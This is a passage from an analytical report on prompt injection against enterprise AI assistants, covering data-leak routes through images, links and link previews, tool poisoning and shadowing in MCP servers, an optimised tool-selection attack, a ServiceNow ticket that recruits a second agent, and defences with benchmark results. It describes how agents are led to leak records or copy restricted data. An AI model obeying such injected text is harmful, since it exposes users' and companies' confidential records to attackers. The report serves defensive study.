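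Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell security products and so have a reason to emphasise the danger. Their demonstrations are still persuasive evidence that the attacks were possible, especially where the vendor of the affected product confirmed and fixed the flaw. They include no estimate of how often such attacks succeed and no documented theft from a real company.

### Controls on links, images and destinations

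The simplest control is for the software to put a link's search text in the search box and wait for Maya to submit it. Atlassian's fix for RovoBlast had a similar effect, since Bugcrowd reports that the crafted links no longer insert instructions and run them automatically. Maya might still press Enter without reading a long query, so the page should also tell her that the text came from a link. Another option is to send the text only to the search index, which returns matching records without a model treating the text as a request.

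Images need a different control because they load without anyone's approval. The application can refuse to load any image whose address the model wrote, and show only images that the software itself retrieved from company records. This is similar to building references from record identifiers. The assistant can then no longer illustrate answers with images from the web.

Reddy and Gujral suggest a signed media proxy, a company server that fetches images for the browser. The proxy accepts only addresses that have a valid signature and haven't expired. The application holds the signing key, so the model can't forge a signature. But the application must also refuse to sign addresses the model composed, or the proxy would fetch the attacker's address just as Teams and Bing did.

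Cleaning the output means removing anything dangerous from an answer before the browser displays it. EchoLeak got through because Copilot's filter looked for particular kinds of link and missed one. A safer filter would keep only a few permitted elements, such as plain text, headings, tables and links to known records. It would therefore remove even kinds of link that its developers had never thought of.

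SearchLeak shows that the timing of output cleaning also matters. Varonis recommends cleaning the output when the page displays it, because a later check can't recall a request the browser has already sent. An assistant can still show its answer as it writes, but the software has to hold back a few characters when they might be the start of an image or link. Users would rarely notice the delay.

The last of these controls restricts where requests can go. A Content Security Policy does this for the browser, but allowing a domain allows every service on it. Varonis advises companies to treat any allowed domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for leaking data. Listing exact addresses instead is safer, but someone has to review the list whenever one of those services adds a feature.

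A browser policy also has no effect on requests from the assistant's own servers, so Rovo's page-opening tool needed a separate restriction. PromptArmor reports that nothing prevented Rovo from opening an address it had put together itself. One fix would be to allow only addresses that the user typed or a web search returned. The software would have to compare the whole address, since an attacker needs only a few extra characters at the end to leak data.

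The table below applies these controls to the published attacks. The middle column is an inference from how each attack worked, and nobody has tested the controls against all of them.

| Control | Attacks it would probably have stopped | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a link waits until the user submits it | SearchLeak, RovoBlast | Instructions in emails, files and invitations |
| The page loads no image addresses written by the model | SearchLeak and the no-click version of EchoLeak | Links that users click, and requests from the assistant's servers |
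| The page displays only permitted elements, and checks them first | EchoLeak, SearchLeak | Requests that never appear in the answer |
| The assistant opens no addresses that it composed | The Rovo document flaw, probably RovoBlast | A choice between complete addresses, as in ZombieAgent |
| The assistant asks before it creates an event that others can see | The Gemini calendar flaw | Users who approve without reading the event |

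Reddy and Gujral produced a larger table of this kind for EchoLeak. The text beside it mentions "our tests", but they state elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the table is best read as what they expect to happen. They expect a strict Content Security Policy to stop the leak. Copilot already had a policy, so the benefit would depend on what "strict" meant, and a policy that still permitted every Teams address would not have stopped the leak.

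### Why closing one exit leaves others

EchoLeak sent data out through Microsoft Teams. After Microsoft fixed it, SearchLeak sent data out through Bing. Both attacks used an image request that passed a browser policy working as written. Fixing the service an attacker used is quick and breaks few other features, which is probably why vendors do it first, but it leaves in place other services that behave the same way.

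An assistant can also leak data through a separate product, such as a messaging app. Many messaging apps show previews of posted links, which their servers create by opening the address. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* reports PromptArmor's finding that an assistant can leak data this way as soon as it posts a link in a chat, before anyone clicks it. The combinations that failed PromptArmor's tests included Microsoft Teams with an assistant built in Copilot Studio. Such an assistant could still leak data in Teams even if its developer had perfectly cleaned its output for a web page.

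Varonis argues that direct internet access isn't always required, because SearchLeak worked even though the assistant couldn't reach the internet itself. Disconnecting the model is therefore not enough to prevent leaks. This is consistent with the lethal trifecta, since Willison counted loading an image, or giving the user a link to click, as ways to communicate externally. The risk depends on whether any part of the system will send out data that the model has chosen.

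ZombieAgent leaked data through the order in which the assistant opened fixed addresses. This sends less data per request than writing the data into an address, but it can still be enough. An assistant that can open any of n fixed addresses and makes k requests in order can send one of nᵏ different messages. With ten addresses and six requests, that is 10⁶, or a million, which covers every six-digit login code. A long contract would take far more requests, so a limit on their number or an alert for unusual bursts could catch the leak, but the same limit might miss a login code.

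A vendor can have the browser and the assistant's servers block all requests to outside servers unless someone has approved the exact purpose and destination. This works better than blocking leak routes one at a time, because new features start out blocked and the vendor doesn't have to predict every way of misusing them. The assistant becomes less useful for questions that need the web, so the vendor might offer web research in a separate session that has no access to company records.

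Customers have fewer options. Ravia found no setting that would have let an administrator prevent EchoLeak, and Microsoft fixed both Copilot flaws on its own servers. For Rovo, Varonis recommends disconnecting unused services, turning off unneeded browsing tools, and keeping legal, HR and finance records out of the assistant's reach. That last step would reduce the amount of data that could leak, but an assistant that can't search finance records is of little use to Maya, who works in finance.

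Administrators also need to check what each setting turns off. The Hacker News notes that if a company runs several Jira products on one site and blocks Rovo for only one of them, Rovo's search and chat remain available through the others. Similarly, turning off web search left Rovo's page-opening tool available. To test for such gaps, a company can put a harmless made-up code in a record, ask the assistant to open a web address on the company's own server that includes the code, and check the server's log for the request. A logged request would show that data can get out by at least one route, but a single failed attempt wouldn't rule out others.

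## How tool descriptions and connected tools change one another's use

In the attacks described so far, the attacker's text reached the assistant in a record, a link or a file. It can also arrive with a tool, because the tool's provider writes the name, description and input notes that the model reads. The provider can therefore influence the model before any search runs.

Suppose the furniture maker connects a parcel tracker from a small software vendor so that staff can ask where a delivery is. The vendor could add a false technical note to the tracker's description, claiming that searches for bank details fail unless they are limited to recent email. When Maya asks for Pellwick's account, the model might then search only recent email and never retrieve the supplier register, even though nobody has changed the search tool and the assistant hasn't used the tracker.

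### Instructions hidden in descriptions

*MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for AI agents, calls this kind of attack "tool poisoning". It reports two experiments with Cursor, an AI coding assistant that can connect to MCP servers.

In one experiment, researchers wrote a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description also instructed the model to read the user's private login key and a file of credentials, and to pass both to the tool in an extra input labelled as a side note. Cursor followed these instructions. It asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show the full input and hid the key completely.

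The other experiment is closer to Maya's case because the malicious tool changed how Cursor used a trusted one. The researchers connected Cursor to a trusted server with a tool for sending email and to a malicious server with another tool for adding numbers. The adding tool's description included a claim that, for technical reasons, all email had to go to a particular address. Cursor sent the user's email to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. It didn't need to call the adding tool, so a log of the tools it called would have listed only the trusted email tool. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing".

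Shadowing works because the model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together. The assistant's software typically stores these descriptions without validating them, according to *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026). Users often see only a simplified version of them. According to *MCPThreatHive* (2026), the notes on a tool's inputs can also carry instructions. A reviewer who reads only the main description could miss these.

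Invariant Labs reported no success rates, and Cursor has changed since early 2025. But the danger isn't confined to research. MITRE's ATLAS entry *AI Agent Tool* notes that attackers have used a poisoned MCP server to steal private user data.

### Four cases and the boundary that fails in each

A tool can cause trouble even if its provider is honest. The parcel tracker could figure in four different attacks:

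| Case | What happens with the tracker | Trust boundary that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious tool | The vendor hides an instruction in the description from the start | Provider to context: the software accepts text about other providers' tools |
| Honest tool changed after approval | A new owner rewrites the description a month later | Approved version to current version: the software doesn't compare them |
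| Honest tool that passes on outsiders' text | The tracker returns a delivery note in which a sender has put instructions | Tool result to context: the outsider's text arrives as the tool's own result |
| Call triggered by another tool's result | The delivery note makes the assistant search Maya's email | Model output to next tool: the software checks Maya's permission, but not what prompted the call |

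An outsider's delivery note can mislead the assistant about a parcel without triggering another tool call. If the note does trigger a call to the search tool, the outsider gains some use of that tool's access to Maya's records. *MCPThreatHive* describes chains of this kind, in which every tool is legitimate and the harm comes from combining them. A company could therefore inspect the tracker and the search tool separately, find nothing wrong with either, and still have an unsafe assistant.

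### Making the assistant choose a particular tool

An attacker can also write a tool description to get the tool chosen. An assistant with hundreds of tools may not have room for all their descriptions, so it searches for the ones closest in meaning to the request, and the model chooses from that shortlist. The attacker's tool has to reach the shortlist and then be chosen, much as a planted record has to rank well and then influence the answer.

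Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, built an attack called ToolHijacker around these two steps. Their attacker publishes one tool but can't see the other tools, the users' requests or the models involved. He therefore builds a practice version with a few sample requests, some invented rival tools and models of his own. He then revises the description, d, to increase this score:

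score(d) = (1/m) × Σ I[E(qᵢ, Top-k(qᵢ; D ∪ {d})) = d]

Here q₁ to qₘ are the sample requests and D is the set of rival tools. Top-k is the shortlist for a request, and E is the tool the practice model picks from it. I equals 1 if the model picks the attacker's tool and 0 otherwise, so the score is the share of sample requests that the tool wins. Shi and colleagues used five sample requests and wrote each description in two parts, one for each step. A test on GPT-4o with one task shows what the parts contributed:

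| Description | Reached the shortlist | GPT-4o chose the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Shortlist part only | 100% | 5% |
| Selection part only | 65% | 63% |

The main tests used seven tasks for each of two tool collections, with 100 wordings of each task. GPT-4o chose the attacker's tool 96% of the time in a collection of 199 genuine tools and 85% in one of 9,650. Claude 3 Haiku was the least susceptible of the eight models, but the attack still succeeded against it at least 70% of the time. A direct instruction to output the tool's name succeeded against GPT-4o only 4% and 27% of the time in the two collections, largely because descriptions containing it seldom reached the shortlist.

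Two models trained to ignore instructions in data still chose the attacker's tool in at least 87% of tests. Shi and colleagues explain that the attacker's tool descriptions contain no jarring instruction and only describe a tool that suits the task. Honest vendors also write descriptions to get their tools chosen, so the boundary between marketing and an attack is hard to define.

These rates apply only once the attacker's tool is in the collection. Maya's administrator chose a handful of tools by hand, which gives an attacker little opportunity, but an assistant that picks from an open marketplace is much more exposed. Shi and colleagues tested models that are now old, and they counted an attack as successful when the model chose the attacker's tool, whether or not any harm followed.

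### What researchers found in public registries

Anyone can publish an MCP server in the public registry. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) examined all 21,643 servers listed there in August 2026. He obtained source code for 14,353 of them and scanned it for eight kinds of weakness. The scanner found no overt tool poisoning. Carelessness was far more common, with about 6.8% of the scanned servers accepting network connections without adequate authentication, after correction for false alarms.

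Kraishan found no overt poisoning among 14,353 servers and calculates that the true rate is below about 0.03%. That limit may be too low, because the scanner looks for poisoning in tool descriptions and recovered them from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. Applying the same formula to those 4,238 repositories alone gives a limit of about 0.09%. The hand-checked sample also contained no poisoned descriptions, so the scanner's miss rate is unknown. Kraishan acknowledges that the scanner can't detect disguised poisoning.

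An earlier study found tool poisoning in a much higher share of servers, 5%, according to *AgentBound* (2025). But it ran a dedicated MCP scanner on only 73 servers, so 5% is about four of them. Kraishan's census is better evidence that overt poisoning is rare in the official registry, though it doesn't cover private servers or other marketplaces.

Among the 8,900 servers with more than one version, 40.6% had changed a description or a destination after publication while keeping the same identifiers. A smaller group of 370 servers (4.2%) had made a riskier change by moving their remote address to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but users cannot tell from the registry whether a move was routine or a takeover.

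Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed every entry in the same registry, including those with a single version, and found slower change. About 11.9% of entries changed in some way within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of the servers he observed often enough never changed during the 89-day study.

Neither study measured the descriptions that matter most for shadowing, the ones each server sends for the model to read when the assistant connects. These are longer than the registry's description, a separate summary of at most 100 characters. The registry keeps no versions of them, so a provider can rewrite them without leaving a trace there.

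A tool's responses can also change while its version number stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) reports repeated tests of tools on 16 live servers. From day 22 onward, the same seven tools gave different responses than at the start, although every recorded server version was unchanged. One of the seven reported current conditions, which normally change, so a different response justifies checking a tool but does not prove an attack.

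### Website chatbots that read customer reviews

Legitimate tools that pass on text written by outsiders are probably a more common problem than poisoned tool descriptions. Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied the first problem in website chatbots in *When AI Meets the Web*. They selected 17 plugins that site owners install to add a chatbot, which can then answer questions from the site's own pages. They found these plugins on 10,417 websites in an August 2024 web archive.

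Researchers installed each plugin on a test site. Fifteen had a feature that copied pages into the chatbot's source material, including customer reviews as well as the owner's product descriptions. A stranger who can post a review can therefore put text in the chatbot's context. Seven plugins made this worse by giving the retrieved text to the model as a system message, the role that models are trained to obey most.

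To see whether real sites had this exposure, Kaya and colleagues randomly chose 100 e-commerce sites with working chatbots, all using the most popular plugin. Product pages on 36 of them displayed customer reviews or comments. The researchers asked the chatbots on those 36 sites about particular customers' complaints, and 13 gave details that could only have come from reviews.

From a sample of 100, the study estimates that about 13% of e-commerce sites had exposed their chatbots to third-party content. The researchers planted nothing on these sites, so the figure measures exposure, not successful attacks. The true share could plausibly be 8% to 21%, and the estimate applies only to users of one plugin. It may also be too low, since the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss customers.

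Kaya and colleagues separately tested attacks on a simulated chatbot for a shop selling water bottles. A planted review was meant to make the chatbot call a second tool, web search, and show results for a competing brand to a customer who had asked about one of the shop's own bottles. They ran the test ten times for each combination of 11 models, three sets of developer instructions and several ways of adding retrieved text.

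When the software labelled the retrieved text as tool output, the attack succeeded in 6% to 13% of runs on average, depending on the developer instructions and on whether tags surrounded the text. When the software appended the same text to the developer's instructions, the average rose to between 28% and 41%. Maya's assistant would also benefit from labelling retrieved text as tool output, which takes almost no effort, but this wouldn't eliminate the risk.

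Kaya and colleagues also built a program that finds the parts of a page containing visitors' posts so the owner can leave them out. It identified the right parts on all ten sites they tried, with one false alarm, for about five cents a page. The researchers told the makers of the two most widely used plugins about the problem with reviews, but neither had acted by the time of the study.

### A support ticket that recruited another agent

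ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist product includes AI agents with different jobs, and an agent that can't complete a task can get help from another. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that someone writing a ticket could exploit this cooperation.

Costello created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read other people's. In the description of a new ticket, he told any agent that read it to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into the new one before doing anything else, and to find another agent if it couldn't do so itself.

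An administrator then used an agent that categorises tickets. It could read and summarise tickets but not change them, so Now Assist called a record management agent that could. Both ran with the administrator's permissions. The second agent read the restricted ticket and copied its text into Costello's ticket, where he could see it. ServiceNow's prompt injection protection was on throughout.

The company had given its agents separate jobs, which should have limited what a misled ticket-reading agent could do, but the link between the agents removed that limit. Costello extracted the data through his own ticket, so he needed no image request or outside server. In other tests, he got agents to give a user administrator rights and to send records out by email.

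Three default settings made the attack possible: the language model supported cooperation between agents, Now Assist put agents from the same channel on one team, and agents on a team could find one another. *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (The Hacker News, 2025) quotes Costello, who described the problem as expected behaviour under those settings rather than "a bug in the AI".

ServiceNow agreed that the behaviour was intended. It said it would not change the system, according to TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, but it updated its documentation to explain the risk. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reports that the company also emailed customers and credited Costello with the finding. The feature was still on by default when that article appeared in early 2026.

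Costello replied that customers should have to turn the feature on themselves. He told AdExchanger that the only real fix was to have a person approve the agents' actions, and conceded that this would undercut the automation customers are paying for. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it gains from publicising the problem, but ServiceNow didn't dispute how the attack worked.

ServiceNow's position accurately describes its software, since each agent did something it had permission to do. But a ticket author with almost no permissions set the task, and the agents carried it out with an administrator's authority. A default that allows this without anyone noticing is hard to defend, even if the code has no bug.

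### Reviewing, pinning and separating tools

Before connecting the parcel tracker, the furniture maker should have someone read everything the tracker sends to the model, including the notes on its inputs, and reject any text about other tools. Software can help. Ten days after its disclosure, Invariant Labs released MCP-Scan, which checks for poisoned and altered descriptions (*Introducing MCP-Scan*, 2025). *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) later tested the scanner on 120 malicious servers built for the study, covering 12 kinds of attack. It flagged four of them, all with poisoned descriptions.

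A tool's code can also do things its description doesn't mention, a problem *MalTool* (2026) examines. The tracker could have a truthful description and still send a copy of every tracking number to a competitor. If the tracker runs on the vendor's servers, the furniture maker can't inspect its code.

Pinning catches changes made after the review. The assistant's software computes a hash of the approved name, description and input notes. A hash is a short value that will almost certainly change if even one character of the text does. The software recomputes the hash whenever it connects and blocks the tool if the values differ. It should also pin the server's address, as Kraishan recommends, because 370 servers moved to new hosts under their old names. Pinning the description does not detect changes to the code behind it.

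The gate tested in *ProbeID* checks whether a tool has changed by sending it test requests and comparing its responses with earlier ones. In a simulation where a tool was switched after approval, the gate reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. It refused only three of the seven live tools whose responses had changed, partly because it had only one test request for most of the four it missed. A malicious provider might also recognise the test requests and answer them honestly.

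With signed versions, the provider attaches a digital signature to each release, and the assistant's software checks that the release came from that provider unaltered. This would expose an impostor who took over a server's address without the signing key. It wouldn't help if the provider was malicious, if someone stole its key, or if a new owner got the key by buying the company. Kraishan found that signing is still largely absent from the MCP ecosystem.

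When a pinned description changes, someone has to decide whether to accept the new one. MCP clients, the programs that connect assistants to servers, don't currently alert users to such changes, according to *MCP-38* (2026). An alert should show the old and new text side by side and go to an administrator, because Maya has no reason to know what a parcel tracker's description should say. If the company had 50 connected servers and they changed as often as Bharti's registry entries, the administrator would see about six alerts a month. That is manageable, but after a year of harmless changes, he might approve a harmful one without reading it closely.

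Keeping unrelated tools in separate contexts prevents shadowing even when a review has missed a harmful description. If the model that writes Maya's searches never reads the tracker's description, the description can't change her search. Separation is harder when she asks whether Pellwick's late cartons have shipped and what the contract says about delays, because the answer needs both tools. The software could pass only a delivery date and a status from a fixed list between the contexts, but passing the courier's full note would let through any injection in it.

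Permissions for each tool limit what a successful injection can do. The tracker needs only a tracking number, so the software can reject any other input. That check would also have stopped the side note in the Cursor experiment. For Now Assist, AppOmni recommends dividing agents into small teams and requiring a person's approval before any agent changes records or sends email. The approval window has to show the complete input, unlike Cursor's.

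These limits can't make the search tool harmless, because Maya's assistant needs to read her records to be useful. They also work only if nobody switches them off elsewhere. Now Assist has a setting, off by default, that lets an agent run all its tools without approval if any one of them is allowed to.

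## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

Maya's assistant has to read outside email to do its job, so it may eventually encounter an injection. Whether the injection works depends on the model and on any filter that examines the text first. Models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions since 2023, and the best now resist more than 99% of single attempts in some tests. But results vary widely between tests, and an attacker can usually try more than once.

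### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the injected goal. If 12 of 20 injected emails make an assistant forward a file, the rate is 60%.

An assistant's score can change a lot with the test conditions, so a tester has to state them. The model's version matters, and so does whether it reasons before answering. The assistant's tools determine what an injection can achieve. An attacker who has seen the user's request can write a better injection than one who is guessing, and 15 attempts will usually produce more successes than a single attempt. The tester also has to decide what counts as success, such as a completed payment or just an attempt to make one.

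A test should also measure how much a defence reduces the assistant's usefulness. An assistant that refuses to open email is safe from injected email, but users can't use it to read their messages. Researchers therefore report utility, the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completes, alongside the attack success rate.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the most widely used benchmarks, measures both. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel agency. It pairs 97 user tasks in these settings with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. In one banking task, the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and the attacker can put instructions in the bill's text. After the assistant has acted, code checks the simulated bank to see where the money went.

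AgentDojo measures how often an assistant completes its tasks without an attack, how often it completes them during an attack, and how often the attack succeeds. The last two scores can both be high, because an assistant can pay a bill correctly and also send money to the attacker.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan and colleagues, 2024) is slightly older and has 1,054 cases, all with the injection in the first tool result. Rashidi (2026) reports in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* that GPT-4 followed the injected instructions 24% of the time. That figure is now mainly of historical interest. Both benchmarks came with attacks written for models of their time, and a newer model may resist those attacks but still be vulnerable to others.

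### A public competition and the 2026 system cards

One remedy is to have people keep inventing attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios.

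Each attacker controlled one piece of outside text, such as an email. In most scenarios the attacker had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. In one example, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of a summary of urgent mail.

About 3.2% of all attempts succeeded. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. Despite Opus 4.5's low overall rate, participants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

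Dziemian and colleagues describe these rates as an upper bound, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess both. But the averages include many failed attempts by beginners, so a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often.

The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, whereas none that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One group of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An injection that works on a strong model may therefore threaten many companies' assistants, regardless of vendor.

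Developers have since reported large improvements in their system cards, the safety documents they publish with new models. The table below combines results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) with Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026).

| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
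|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated attacks | Average success per query | 3.77% | 0.21% | Not given |
| Gray Swan attacks, Anthropic's results | At least one success in 15 attempts | 20.0% | Not given | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan attacks, OpenAI's results | At least one success in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | Not given |
| Simulated message board with planted instructions | Runs in which the model followed them | 52% | 0% | Not given |

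GPT-5.6 Sol's results range from under 4% to 52%, depending on the test. The 52% comes from the message-board test, which OpenAI repeatedly revised to draw out bad behaviour, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use. It does show that a model with a low average can still be much more vulnerable to a particular kind of attack.

The table's figures for Opus 5 and Astra come from different tests, so they also don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. According to TechFeed, Anthropic used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, while OpenAI's set had 1,810 attacks. Sol was tested on both and did worse on OpenAI's, so some of the gap between Opus 5 and Astra probably comes from the tests. The ranking of models can also change from one test to another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and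 Luna, failed less often than Sol in OpenAI's automated test, at 3.32% and 2.94%. In Anthropic's results, the other GPT-5.6 models were less robust than Sol.

Anthropic also reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, which The Decoder covered under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2%. The result also covers Anthropic's own browser software, not an enterprise search tool.

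OpenAI has retired the tests most relevant to Maya's assistant, its evaluations for connectors and for search and function calling, because recent models almost always passed them. According to VentureBeat's comparison, the connector test used known attacks, so passing it is weak evidence that a model resists new ones. VentureBeat also found no published injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models. A company choosing between assistants may therefore have no figures for the task it cares about.

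### Where in the task the injection appears

Most benchmarks put the injection in a fixed place. In May 2026, Rashidi varied its position in the sequence of tool results. The agents alternated between reasoning and calling tools in 20 office scenarios involving calendars, email, files, permissions and deletions. An attack counted as successful only if the agent put the attacker's target, such as an email address, into a call to a tool that could act on it.

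OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, followed the injection in 60% of runs when it was in the first tool result. The rate fell to 20% in the second result, 10% in the third and zero after that. The model hadn't simply become more careful. In many runs it finished the task before it reached the injection, as Rashidi's breakdown shows:

| Position of the injection | Runs that reached it, out of 20 | Runs that followed it | Share of those reaching it that followed it |
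|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 | 12 | 67% |
| Second | 7 | 4 | 57% |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Fourth | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| Fifth | 1 | 0 | 0% |

Every scenario was designed around three tools, so the agent rarely needed a fourth or fifth call. Rashidi calculates that cleaning only the first tool result would have stopped 12 of the 18 successful attacks, though that share would probably be lower for longer tasks. The first result still matters most for Maya's assistant, because it usually calls the company search first.

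Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the injection. But when the injection was in the first result, Haiku made no tool calls in nine of the 20 runs, so it resisted the injected text in only 11. Zero successful attacks in 11 runs could still occur if the true success rate were above 20%. In the much larger public competition, attacks on the same model succeeded 1.3% of the time.

Rashidi also varied the wording of the injected instruction for GPT-4o mini. A plain request succeeded in 25% of runs, and one that assigned the model a new role succeeded in 75%. With only 20 runs per wording, none of the differences from the original wording was statistically significant.

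### A search agent with a company secret

Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, tested a setup closer to enterprise search. Their agent could open web pages and search a fictional company's knowledge base, which contained a secret about one project. The user asked for a summary of a blog post. Hidden text in the post told the agent to look up the secret and send it to the attacker's server in a web request. The researchers used the server's log to check whether the attack had worked.

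The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways and made 12 versions of each, including the original, for 1,068 attacks. They tried every attack once on each of 28 models, with no defences beyond the models' own training.

Grok 4 leaked the secret in 72.4% of trials. The next highest rates were 29.1% for Mercury and 28.3% for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. Six models never leaked it, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 nano and two small Amazon models. Size didn't explain the differences, since Hermes 4, with 405 billion parameters, leaked it in only 0.1% of trials.

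Some of the 0% attack success rates may overstate the models' resistance. The attack required several steps in the right order, so a weak model could have failed to leak the secret because it couldn't carry out the instructions. The researchers also tried each attack only once. However, they sent the agent straight to the malicious page, so the rates don't account for the difficulty of getting that page into the search results.

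Grok 4 was by far the most vulnerable model here, but it ranked just behind the Claude models in resistance when Dziemian and colleagues reran their successful attacks. So a company shouldn't choose a model based on a single ranking.

### Marking untrusted text

The simplest defences change how the software presents tool results to the model. Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2024, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. The developer's instructions explain the marking and tell the model never to obey anything that carries it. The software can mark the text in three ways:

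| Method | What the software does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiting | Puts a special marker before and after the text | An attacker who learns the markers can copy them |
| Datamarking | Replaces every space with an unusual character, as in `Pellwick^has^changed^banks` | The text takes up more of the context |
| Encoding | Converts the whole text into a code, such as Base64, which the model has to decode | Weaker models make mistakes when they read it |

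An attacker can forge the end of a delimited block, as Bargury's team forged Copilot's record markers. Datamarking and encoding spread the signal through the whole text, so the software would mark the forged ending along with the rest of the email.

In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues reported that spotlighting reduced attack success on GPT models from more than 50% to below 2%, with little effect on ordinary tasks. Delimiting alone is much weaker. In AgentDojo's tests on GPT-4o, attacks succeeded about 42% of the time with delimiting and roughly half the time without it. Spotlighting adds modest overhead. Base64 makes text about a third longer, and the application has to remove the marks from anything the model quotes to Maya.

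PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft uses spotlighting in its products. The method still depends on the model following the developer's explanation of the marking, and a sufficiently persuasive email can make that less likely even when every space in it is marked.

### Training the model which text to obey

A developer can also train the model to give some text less authority. OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) does this with examples in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text. When a tool result in an example contains an injection, training makes the model more likely to give the answer it would have written without the injection.

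OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3.5 Turbo and reported a 63% improvement in resisting attempts to extract the developer's instructions. The training also helped against kinds of attack that weren't in the training examples, but it made the model sometimes refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks. Rall and colleagues credit this training for the low leak rates of OpenAI's models, but they didn't compare the same model with and without it.

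*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2025) combines training with a change to the input format. The software separates the request from the data with reserved markers, and deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge a new section in an email. The developers also train the model on examples that have an instruction in the data section and a correct answer that responds only to the request.

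*SecAlign*, from some of the same researchers, gives the model two answers to each training example. One answers the user and the other follows the injection. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)])

Here x is the input, including the injection, y₊ is the answer to the user, and y₋ is the answer that follows the injection. π is the probability the model assigns to an answer during training, and π₀ is the probability it assigned before training. β sets the weight of the comparison, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as y₊ becomes more likely and y₋ less likely, so the model learns both to answer the user and to avoid following the injection.

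StruQ and SecAlign both reduced the success rate of simple attacks to around zero in their developers' tests. Attacks that a computer had optimised against the model were harder to stop, but SecAlign kept their success rate below 15% on five models. StruQ reduced one model's score for general helpfulness by 4.5%, while SecAlign left it about the same.

Attacks that don't look like instructions can still get through. StruQ and SecAlign, two trained defences, failed against ToolHijacker's attractive tool descriptions. Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model was also tested in the public competition, in a group of open-weight models (ones anyone can download). Dziemian and colleagues found this group generally less robust than the Claude and GPT models. A fair test of the training method would instead compare the SecAlign model with the same Meta model before that training.

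OpenAI now trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker. The failure rate on indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red for that test, so the improvement may partly reflect practice against the same kind of attacker. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is proportionally smaller, but it is better evidence of resistance to other people's attacks.

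### Screening the text

A detector can examine retrieved text before the assistant's model acts on it. The detector is usually a classifier, a smaller model trained on examples of injections and harmless text. The software blocks or flags records that score above a chosen threshold, as the filter in *SearchInject* does. Microsoft's Prompt Shields is a commercial example.

In AgentDojo's tests on GPT-4o, a classifier reduced attack success to about 8%, but its false alarms also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 69% to about 41%. Raising the classifier's threshold would let the assistant complete more of these tasks but would also let more attacks through. Newer classifiers may strike a better balance, but attackers can word their instructions to avoid detection, as in EchoLeak, where the email was addressed to a human reader.

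### Looking for injections in the model's internal activity

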